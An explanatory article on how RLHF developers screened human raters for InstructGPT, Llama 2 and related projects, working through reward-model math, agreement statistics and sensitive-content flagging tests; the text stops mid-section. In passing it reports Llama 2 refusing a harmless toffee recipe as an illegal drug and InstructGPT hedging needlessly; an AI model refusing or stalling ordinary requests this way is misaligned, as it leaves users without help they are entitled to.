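# Screening tests for raters in published RLHF pipelines

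## How raters' choices train a model, and where screening comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. A model that predicts text well may still not do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the model produced three more requests for stories.

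Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, though nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply. RLHF therefore uses people's choices to train a model. These choices come from raters, whom developers pay to compare, grade or write answers (the papers also call them labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers). Developers find raters on freelance platforms such as Upwork, on Amazon's task marketplace MTurk, or through data vendors. Some developers first give candidates a screening test, a task whose result decides whether they may work as raters.

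### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 designed to follow instructions. Other developers have varied the details, but most follow the same outline.

1. Raters write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate, and the developer trains the language model on them.
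2. Raters see several of the model's answers to one prompt and rank them. Each judgment that one answer is better than another is a comparison. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
3. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

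If several raters judge the same answers, the developer also has to combine their judgments before the second step can finish. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater label most comparisons, so that person's choice went into the training data unchanged.

### From a choice to a reward

The second step needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out like this. Give every answer a positive strength, $p$. The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is A's share of the two strengths together:

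$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Now write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. A little algebra gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = r_A - r_B$$

The difference in reward between two answers equals the log odds that a rater will prefer the first. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that the rater picks the first answer is 50%. If its reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Because predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and it shifted the scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged 0.

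*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

One example in OpenAI's instructions to raters is a request for a story about a wise frog. OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers at a time. A rater who ranks four stories produces six pairs, including one in which story A ranks above story B. If the partly trained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. If the two scores were reversed, the penalty would be 0.31 and training would change them much less.

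The frog story is not used after that. For the third step, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how far training could exploit the reward model's mistakes. The rater's choice now has only a slight effect on how the reward model scores later answers, most of which no rater will ever read. The method is attractive because a few tens of thousands of ranked prompts can steer a model that goes on to answer any number of prompts. For the same reason, the identity of the raters matters more than the size of their task would suggest.

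The reward is a prediction of what raters would choose, which can differ from the quality of the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another recent textbook, points out that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Comparisons also don't record the rater's reasons. A single choice doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity, so the reward model has to infer a single scale from many such choices.

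Reward models' scores can predict raters' choices rather well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked Anthropic's reward models against comparisons held back from training. For models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the predicted probabilities matched the raters' choices very closely; models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. According to Bai and colleagues, users will prefer the high-scoring answers at the predicted rate provided that the crowdworkers represent those users well.

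Disagreement among raters also affects the reward. If three quarters of a pool would choose A, the penalty over many comparisons is smallest when A's score leads by log 3, about 1.1 points. If the pool splits evenly, the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal. The reward therefore depends on who is in the pool. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

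### Five projects

Five projects make it possible to compare how developers chose that group.

- WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with quoted references, mainly on whether the references supported the claims and whether the answer was useful.
- InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) had raters write demonstrations and rank answers, largely to prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface.
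- Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) come from conversations between crowdworkers and a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one set the crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest reply; in the other the crowdworker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.
- Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) is a dialogue agent that can cite web pages. Its raters picked the best of several replies, and in a separate task tried to make it break a stated rule, such as the rule against financial advice, and then judged whether it had.
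- Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) is a family of language models with a chat version. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers on helpfulness or on safety, and marked how much better their choice was.

All five date from 2021 to 2023, which is old for this field. They are useful because the developers published how they selected raters in enough detail to examine.

Some of these pools were small. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 contractors did the work and the top five supplied around half the data. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep. In pools like these, admitting or rejecting one prolific person can noticeably shift the training data.

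### Four ways to shape the judgments

A developer can change the judgments it gets from a pool of raters in several ways. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosopher's account of what raters are for, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between how developers select raters, instruct them, validate their answers and combine those answers. Coyne also complains that developers' reasons for such choices are often partial or missing. For the study of screening, it helps to sort these choices by when they take effect.

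Developers screen raters before the work begins. In the best-known test, for InstructGPT, OpenAI gave candidates sample tasks and hired those who did well. Eligibility limits also apply at this stage but involve no test. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for Sparrow, DeepMind admitted only native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. Anthropic began with US-based MTurk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification.

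Training and instructions change how admitted raters answer. DeepMind had Sparrow's raters work through five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the researchers' answer and an explanation. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for InstructGPT's raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. A rater following the instructions could therefore choose differently between the same two answers at each stage. Instructions may also affect how the finished model answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to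 reward epistemic humility.

Developers also monitor raters while they work. OpenAI tracked how often WebGPT's raters agreed with the researchers and with each other. Anthropic's researchers read samples of their crowdworkers' conversations, listed the people they wanted to keep working with, and banned a small number whose data were very poor.

Removal happens after the rater has answered. For some of Sparrow's tasks, DeepMind kept data only from raters who had passed comprehension checks, which test whether a person has understood the instructions. Anthropic removed doubtful judgments rather than particular raters' data, discarding comparisons in which the crowdworker had marked the weakest available preference.

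In practice, these categories overlap. WebGPT's candidates were screened through a paid trial in which they did a few hours of ordinary work. Anthropic's list of preferred crowdworkers came from monitoring, but it then acted as a screen for all later data collection.

The distinction still matters because only screening determines whose judgments the developer never collects. A developer who removes data afterwards still has it, and can train one reward model with the discarded comparisons and one without. A rater dismissed halfway through leaves some comparisons behind. The developer can also study the effect of instructions by giving the same people the same pairs under different wording. But a candidate who fails a screening test leaves only test answers, so there are no comparisons from rejected candidates to train on. Little of value is missing if the test rejected careless people, but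 if it rejected careful people with different views, inspecting the finished dataset won't reveal it.

Researchers can get around this by deliberately hiring raters without testing them. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, recruiting a second group from the same vendors. But it used these held-out raters only to evaluate the finished models, so none of their choices went into an InstructGPT reward model.

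### Two kinds of agreement

Developers can check raters by comparing their answers with the researchers' answers or with each other's. Researcher agreement is the share of items on which a rater gives the same answer as the researchers, and inter-rater agreement is the share on which two raters give the same answer. The two measures can differ widely, although published discussions sometimes treat both as "quality". For example, two raters who always pick the longer response agree with each other on every item but may match the researchers on only half.

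Raters who agree with the researchers must also agree with each other to some extent, though the reverse link is weaker. Suppose two raters each match the researchers on 80% of choices between two answers. The raters differ only on items where exactly one of them departs from the researchers. That is at most 40% of items, so they agree on at least 60%. If their departures are independent, they agree on 68%. A developer who hires for agreement with researchers therefore also gets some inter-rater agreement, and should not count it as separate evidence that the raters are right.

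Raw agreement percentages also need a baseline. Two raters choosing at random agree half the time when there are two answers, but only a third of the time when there are three, as in Sparrow's main evaluation. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide the result by the maximum possible improvement over chance. With two equally likely answers, a raw rate of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Ties also affect the percentage. Nakano and colleagues let raters call two answers equally good, and counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other chose an answer. Percentages from different projects are therefore only roughly comparable, even before accounting for how hard the items were.

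## Tests of agreement with researchers

Two of the five projects required candidates to agree with researchers. Candidates for InstructGPT ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of its researchers. Candidates for Llama 2 graded and ranked answers, and Meta passed those who matched its own team often enough. OpenAI published a pass mark of 75%, and Meta published pass marks of 80% on one test and about 87% on another. The researchers' own choices have to serve as the answer key because nobody has an independent list of right answers to a question like which of two stories is better.

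### How OpenAI came to want agreement

Testing raters' agreement with researchers grew out of a disappointing result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers bought the raters' choices from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and sent it written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

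Raters chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, and their choice matched the researchers' only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on this kind of task.

OpenAI set out to close that gap in its next summarization project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that raters thought the earlier model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. OpenAI therefore trained raters to agree with the researchers and checked their agreement throughout the project.

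OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves and hired a few raters to do the same, so that they could discuss disagreements before drafting instructions for everyone else. New recruits then received paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the recruits who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the weakest performers. The process trained recruits as well as screening them, since the feedback could teach them the researchers' preferences.

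It made sense to ask for agreement in that project. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired raters because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. If the rater's job is to stand in for the researchers, disagreeing with them is a mistake by definition, however thoughtful the rater's reasons.

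OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to do what its users intended, but the researchers were not those users, and their rankings were also judgments about what a customer would want. A candidate's agreement with them was therefore only indirect evidence that the candidate could judge users' intentions well.

### InstructGPT's ranking test

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria for choosing them from a larger pool of candidates: how well their rankings agreed with researchers' rankings, how well they flagged sensitive content, how well they answered sensitive prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they said they felt able to judge.

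For the ranking test, OpenAI gave candidates prompts submitted by customers, with several model answers to each. Candidates ranked the answers by overall quality, and OpenAI measured how closely they agreed with the researchers' labels. It used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Because self-assessments can't be quantified, OpenAI made its final selection by judgment, using anonymized results. A candidate with 73% agreement and excellent written answers could presumably still be selected.

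OpenAI said it wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. The ranking test seems poorly suited to finding raters with that sensitivity, because it scores candidates on how closely their rankings match the researchers'. A candidate who ranked answers differently to reflect another group's preferences would lose marks.

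### Llama 2's four tests

Meta's process was longer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe four tests:

1. Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes.
2. Forty-two questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, with two written answers among them. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, and Meta marked the written ones by hand.
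3. Thirty-one questions that asked candidates to grade answers to prompts and to rank different answers to the same prompt. Meta first collected responses from members of its own team. Candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions.
4. Written answers to at least six of 18 prompts.

"More than 26" on the 31-question test means at least 27, or 87%. This is the strictest published agreement requirement among the five projects.

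Meta's 42-question test required candidates to agree with "our criteria", while its 31-question test required them to agree with "our preferences". A company can write down its criteria for candidates to study, but preferences are harder to study for. A candidate who knows every guideline may still prefer the other answer and lose the same mark as one who never read the guidelines.

More data also depended on Meta's raters than on OpenAI's. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, while InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

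### From a ranking to a percentage

Ouyang and colleagues don't give the formula they used to turn the InstructGPT candidates' rankings into a percentage for comparison with the cutoff. The natural method is to split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did when it trained the reward model, and calculate the percentage of pairs that the candidate ordered the same way as the researchers.

With $K$ answers, each answer pairs with $K-1$ others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so a ranking contains

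$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine answers give 36.

Suppose the researchers rank four answers A, B, C, D. A candidate who ranks them A, C, B, D has one of the six pairs in the wrong order and scores 83%. A candidate who ranks them B, C, D, A has three pairs wrong and scores 50%, even though the only mistake was to put the best answer last. Swapping the two best answers lowers the score as much as swapping the two worst. No score between 67% and 83% is possible on a single ranking of four, so a candidate needs at least five correct pairs to meet a 75% cutoff.

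A candidate who ranks at random will put any given pair in the researchers' order half the time, so the expected score is 50% however many answers are ranked. But individual scores vary widely. Four answers form six pairs and have 24 possible orders. One of these orders matches the researchers on all six pairs and three match on five, so a guesser gets five or more right one time in six. If the six pairs came from six different prompts, a guesser would do this only about one time in nine.

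Pairs from one ranking are not independent. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so the third pair adds no information. This redundancy grows with the length of the ranking. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine measure a guesser's score about as precisely as 14 separate pairs would. OpenAI found the same dependence when training the reward model. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused the model to overfit in a single pass, so OpenAI had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. The number of prompts in a screening test is therefore a better guide to how informative the test is than the number of pairs.

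OpenAI's labelling website encouraged raters to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training the reward model. If it also dropped them from the screening score, candidates who marked the hardest pairs as ties had an advantage, because those pairs didn't count.

### Subtracting luck

InstructGPT's cutoff of 75% agreement is less demanding than it sounds, because a rater who guessed would match the researchers on about half of all pairs. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the researchers' choice, 75% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

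An agreement score does not show whether a candidate is guessing or sincerely disagrees with the researchers. A candidate who matches the researchers on half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest would score 75% on average. So would a careful candidate who never guesses but sincerely prefers the other answer on a quarter of the pairs, and their kappas would also be the same. A developer could tell them apart by repeating the questions a week later, when the first would contradict about a quarter of their earlier answers and the second would contradict none. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes repeating questions in this way.

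Correcting for chance doesn't deal with shortcuts either. If the researchers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a candidate who always picks the longer one without reading the answers scores 70%, close to a soft cutoff of 75%. If the researchers code each choice as "left" or "right" and shuffle the positions, kappa is 0.40 and the candidate appears to know something. If they code the same choices as "longer" or "shorter", kappa is zero. The correction works only if the researchers have already guessed the shortcut. OpenAI had good reason to worry about shortcuts after the trouble with copied summaries.

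Kappa helps most in comparing tests with different numbers of options. The table applies the correction to the figures so far, assuming that people choose every option equally often.

| Whose agreement | Options | Raw | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with raters on Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
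| Researchers with one another, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Researchers with raters, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with a candidate at InstructGPT's cutoff | 2 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |

After correction, the researchers' agreement with one another hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, although the uncorrected figure rose from 60% to 73%. Agreement between researchers and raters nearly doubled. The closer training and monitoring probably account for some of that increase, but the two projects compared summaries from different models, and some sets of summaries are easier to tell apart than others.

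Meta's pass marks are harder to convert to kappa because its tests mixed rankings with grades. If every question had offered two equally likely answers, 80% would correspond to a kappa of 0.60, and 27 out of 31 to 0.74. Both kappas would be higher if the questions had more options, because raters would be less likely to match the researchers by chance.

### What the researchers themselves would score

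A pass mark for agreement with researchers needs an upper limit because the researchers who supply the answers disagree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers chose the same summary 73% of the time, with a standard error of four percentage points.

The figure comes from summaries of Reddit posts, so it doesn't apply directly to answers to OpenAI customers' prompts. But if researchers disagreed about InstructGPT's test pairs about as often as they did about those summaries, and one researcher supplied the answer key, a typical colleague would score 73% and fall just short of the cutoff.

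The raters in the summarization project did slightly better than that, agreeing with researchers 77% of the time. It sounds impossible for raters to match the researchers more often than the researchers match each other. It may be nothing, since the gap of four points is about the size of its own standard error. But it could also be real, as a simple model shows. Say that each pair has a consensus answer, and that each researcher independently gives it 84% of the time. Two researchers then agree on

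$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

of pairs. A rater who always gave the consensus answer would match any one researcher 84% of the time. So in this model the ceiling is 84%, and a steady rater can beat a researcher at agreeing with researchers.

Scores also depend on how many people wrote the key. If the key were the majority choice of three researchers, a fourth researcher would score 79% in the same model, and the perfectly steady rater 93%. The typical researcher would then pass the 75% cutoff, which they would fail if only one colleague had written the key. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it pooled raters. The majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

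### Were the test questions easier than the work?

Some pairs are much harder to judge than others. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same finished model, and about 80% of the time when an early model wrote one and a person wrote the other. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed together. A developer can therefore change candidates' scores substantially by choosing different pairs, or by having researchers discuss and settle the answers first.

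Meta's data support the same conclusion. Its helpfulness reward model predicted the raters' choices in 81% of the comparisons they had marked "significantly better", but in only 55% of those where they thought the difference negligible or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues report that agreement between raters was also lowest when the two models being compared were closely matched. Three raters judged each pair of answers in Meta's final evaluations, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa.

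OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summarization pairs. A member of Meta's team who agreed with the answer key at that rate would pass Meta's test, with 27 or more of 31 questions right, only about 5% of the time. It seems unlikely that Meta set a test nearly all of its own team would fail, so probably either its questions were much clearer than the summarization pairs or the team had already settled on its answers.

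There is a decent argument for using questions with clear answers. Anyone who gets them wrong has probably misread the task or stopped paying attention, so a developer can reasonably reject that person. A low score on close questions may reflect only a difference in taste.

Testing raters on clear questions has a drawback, because their work consists largely of close ones. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models at the same stage of training, and Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that pairs of similar outputs, which make up much of the training data, have no clear right answer. A rater who scores 90% on clear questions can still disagree with the researchers on half of the close ones, and the screening test would not have predicted this.

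Once hired, InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (the raters whom OpenAI hired without a test agreed on 77.3%). The 72.6% rate doesn't prove that the raters also agreed with the researchers, because they may have shared a habit or a view that the researchers did not. If they instead departed from the researchers independently, each would have to match the researchers about 84% of the time to produce that rate.

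### How much a short test can tell

Even with a perfect key and well-chosen questions, luck decides some of the results. The following example is illustrative and uses no developer's data. A test has 40 questions and a pass mark of 80%, so a candidate needs 32. This is close to Meta's 42-question test without the two written answers. Give each candidate a true rate of agreement, meaning the share of questions on which that person would match the researchers if the test went on forever, and let the questions be independent. The chance of passing is then the chance of at least 32 successes in 40 tries:

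$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=32}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{40-k}$$

where $p$ is the true rate. The table gives the result for three candidates, along with the same calculation for a test of 31 questions that requires 27.

| True agreement | Passes with 32 of 40 | Passes with 27 of 31 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 59% | 23% | 14% |
| 90% | 98% | 81% | 79% |

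The 40-question test separates candidates whose true agreement is 70% from those at 90% very well, but it is close to useless for anyone near the pass mark. For example, a candidate whose true agreement is exactly 80% has a 41% chance of failing.

If 100 applicants include 40 with a true agreement rate of 70%, 40 at 80% and 20 at 90%, about 48 of them pass, including 4 from the lowest group, 24 from the middle and nearly all of the highest. Average true agreement rises from 78% among the applicants to 83% among those who pass, which is a worthwhile gain for an hour or so of testing. However, the test also rejects 16 people who meet the 80% standard exactly, and 4 who fall ten points short of it pass by luck.

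A second test makes a large difference. If chance affects the two results independently, only 14% of candidates whose true agreement rate is 80% pass both tests, compared with 79% of those whose true rate is 90%. With both pass marks in the eighties, a candidate therefore needs a true rate closer to 90% to be reasonably sure of passing both. Meta's candidates also had to pass the writing tests.

A developer could ask more questions instead. With 160 questions and the same 80% pass mark, the 70% candidate's chance of passing falls from 11% to well under 1%. The 80% candidate still has only slightly better than an even chance, and more questions would not fix this because the pass mark equals that candidate's true rate.

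On a test of 40 separate questions, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 75% will typically score about seven points above or below that. Tests whose questions come from rankings are noisier, because 40 pairs could come from as few as seven rankings of four answers and would then carry less information than 40 separate questions. A firm cutoff that admitted people at 76% and rejected people at 74% would therefore sort them mostly by luck, which is a good argument for OpenAI's soft cutoff. However, a soft cutoff leaves the researchers discretion, which gives their opinions a second chance to influence who gets in.

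## Tests of recognising sensitive content

Some prompts given to InstructGPT's raters involved sex, violence or politics, so OpenAI tested whether candidates noticed such content. Meta did something similar for Llama 2. Both companies scored candidates against their own staff's answers, as they did for rankings. But most text is not sensitive, so a candidate who notices no sensitive content can still agree with the researchers most of the time.

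### Flags, and a question about cultural groups

Ouyang and colleagues describe two ways OpenAI tested whether candidates could recognise sensitive content. In one, the researchers compiled and labelled a set of prompts and answers, some of them sensitive. They counted an item as sensitive if it could provoke strong negative feelings, whether by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. Candidates labelled the same items, and OpenAI looked for 75% agreement with the researchers' labels, again as a soft cutoff.

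This definition is based on feelings, not wrongdoing, so a polite question about abortion law and a fair answer to it both count as sensitive. A flag means that the text needs care, though it may be acceptable.

OpenAI also wanted a team whose members could, between them, recognise sensitive content in many areas. Ouyang and colleagues explain that for legal reasons they could not use demographic criteria to hire contractors from many backgrounds, so they asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The question is about ability, but the answers will often overlap with background. For example, a candidate from Bangladesh is more likely than one from Brazil to feel confident about identifying insults in Bengali.

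The answers can show which topics a team doesn't cover. If nearly everyone lists American politics and nobody lists caste, the developer knows that the next hire should be able to recognise sensitive content about caste. Agreement scores can't show these gaps because they compare every candidate with the same answer key.

Self-assessment can't show whether candidates can recognise sensitive content about the groups they list. Their answers reflect how confident they feel, and anyone who wants the job has a reason to list many groups. Someone who knows a group well may leave it off the list because they know how much its members disagree about what is offensive. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe any test of candidates on items about the groups they listed. OpenAI could have run one, but it would have needed someone qualified to mark the answers.

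OpenAI surveyed its raters anonymously after hiring them. None of the 19 who responded identified as Indigenous or Middle Eastern, but about half the team didn't respond, and some of those raters may have belonged to these groups. If none did, OpenAI was relying on people outside these groups who said they could recognise offensive speech about them.

### Meta's questions on sensitive topics

According to Touvron and colleagues, the sensitive-topic questions in Meta's 42-question test measured candidates' alignment with the company's guidelines. Meta's instructions for writing answers, which may indicate what those guidelines contain, prohibit sexually explicit content and content that promotes crime, dangerous behaviour or abuse. OpenAI's definition of sensitive content instead requires raters to estimate how people will feel.

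The 80% pass mark covered the sensitive-topic and ranking questions together, and Meta did not publish how many there were of each. If 20 of the 40 questions without a written answer were on sensitive topics, a candidate who got all the ranking questions right could miss eight of those 20 and still pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that someone can apply the guidelines on sensitive topics.

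### One flag, three possible reasons

A candidate might flag an item because it upsets them, because they expect it to upset other people, or because they think the answer would do harm. Being upset is a reaction that requires no knowledge of anyone else, while expecting others to be upset is a prediction about them. To judge that an answer is harmful, the candidate has to consider what might happen after someone reads it.

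A prompt can be sensitive without upsetting the rater or leading to a harmful answer. For example, a joke prompt in the Llama 2 paper asks whether the Republican Party is depicted as an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. A version of Llama 2 answered that this was not the reason, and traced the symbol to a nineteenth-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. The prompt is sensitive under OpenAI's definition because it is political and insulting. But a rater who finds the joke funny is not upset by it, and can reasonably judge the answer harmless because it corrects the insult and explains the symbol's origin.

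These judgments are all compatible, but a candidate who flags only what they find upsetting or harmful would not flag this item and would lose a mark. A Republican who felt insulted would get the mark, and so would someone who wasn't insulted but knew that Republicans might be. The developer can't tell from the flag alone whether the candidate felt insulted or recognised that others might.

The difference also matters for training. Another version of Llama 2 told the user the elephant was a hurtful stereotype and never explained where the symbol came from. Touvron and colleagues list this answer as an error, but a rater who thinks any direct answer to a sensitive question is harmful would presumably prefer it.

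Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it stopped because they had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the answer. Toxic text would be harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot, for instance, but useful for training a toxicity detector. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class.

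There is good evidence that people distinguish their own reaction from other people's. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings from 637 people in the United States and United Kingdom. The raters judged 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model had generated from it, scoring how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

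| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Black and White raters differed by 0.43 points when speaking for themselves, but by only 0.20 when predicting other people's reactions. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. A flagging test is therefore less likely to penalize candidates for their background if its instructions clearly ask about other people's reactions. OpenAI's definition suggests this reading, since it covers whatever "could" provoke strong feelings.

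The definition of sensitive content doesn't specify how many people have to be upset, and almost any text could upset somebody. Two sensible candidates can agree that a joke would offend one reader in twenty and still give different answers on a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI dealt with this better when it had raters evaluate the toxicity of its models' output on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 included text that some people could consider toxic.

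### What 75% agreement means when sensitive items are rare

About 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were marked as sensitive. On a sample with the same share of sensitive prompts, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers about 93% of the time, above the 75% cutoff.

A much better candidate could have lower overall agreement than the one who flagged nothing. If 69 of 1,000 prompts are sensitive, a candidate who catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the ordinary prompts will flag 62 prompts correctly and 93 wrongly. Their overall agreement is 90%, three points lower than that of the candidate who flagged nothing.

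Two separate rates avoid the problem. Sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the share of sensitive items that the candidate flags. Specificity is the share of ordinary items that the candidate leaves alone. If $s$ is the share of sensitive items in the test, then

$$\text{agreement} = s \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - s) \times \text{specificity}$$

When $s$ is small, agreement depends almost entirely on specificity. The table shows how the same five hypothetical candidates would score on tests with different shares of sensitive items.

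| Candidate | Sensitivity | Specificity | 7% sensitive | 25% sensitive | 50% sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 93% | 75% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| Flags too little | 60% | 95% | 93% | 86% | 78% |
| Flags too much | 95% | 60% | 62% | 69% | 78% |
| Accurate on both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

OpenAI did not publish the share of sensitive items in its test. The researchers built the set for this purpose, so they probably included far more than 7%. Still, a 75% cutoff excludes people who flag nothing only if more than a quarter of the items are sensitive. If the test were split evenly between sensitive and ordinary items, the candidate who flags nothing and the one who flags everything would both fail. The candidate who flags too little and the one who flags too much would both score 78%, although they make opposite mistakes.

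Cohen's kappa correctly gives a candidate who flags nothing a score of zero, but it still varies with the share of sensitive items in the test. A candidate who is 90% accurate on both sensitive and non-sensitive items gets a kappa of 0.51 when 7% of items are sensitive and 0.80 when half are. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in both cases, provided the items are equally difficult.

A developer also needs to know which kind of mistake a candidate makes, because the consequences differ. A candidate who flags too little may let a threat pass as ordinary text, while one who flags too much may react to words without considering what they mean. Llama 2 made the second kind of mistake when it refused to give a user a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of toffee, on the grounds that it was an illegal drug. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing anything can accept some false alarms,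 but can't make that choice from a single agreement percentage, which counts both kinds of mistake together.

Reporting the two rates separately is only useful if the test has enough sensitive items. If 7% of the items in a 40-item test were sensitive, there would be about three of them, so the measured sensitivity could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With 20 sensitive items, a candidate whose true sensitivity is 80% would typically score within about nine percentage points of that figure. This is a good reason to include a much higher proportion of sensitive items than raters will meet in their work.

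### How much judgments vary with background

So far, the tests have used the researchers' flags as the correct answers. Studies of raters from different backgrounds give some idea of how much another team's flags might differ.

Two datasets from 2023 established that groups of raters judge content differently. Researchers at the University of Michigan collected one of them, POPQUORN, through Prolific, a company that supplies study participants. For the part on offensiveness, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments, according to *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Prolific's *New research warns of AI bias dangers* (2023) reports that Black participants found the same comments significantly more offensive than other racial groups. People aged 60 or over also tended to find them more offensive than younger people, while men and women did not differ significantly. Prolific has a commercial interest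 in developers caring about who their raters are, and its summary gives no effect sizes.

In DICES-350, 112 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of these ratings, which found that White men were more likely to call conversations safe and that Latinx and multiracial raters called more of them unsafe.

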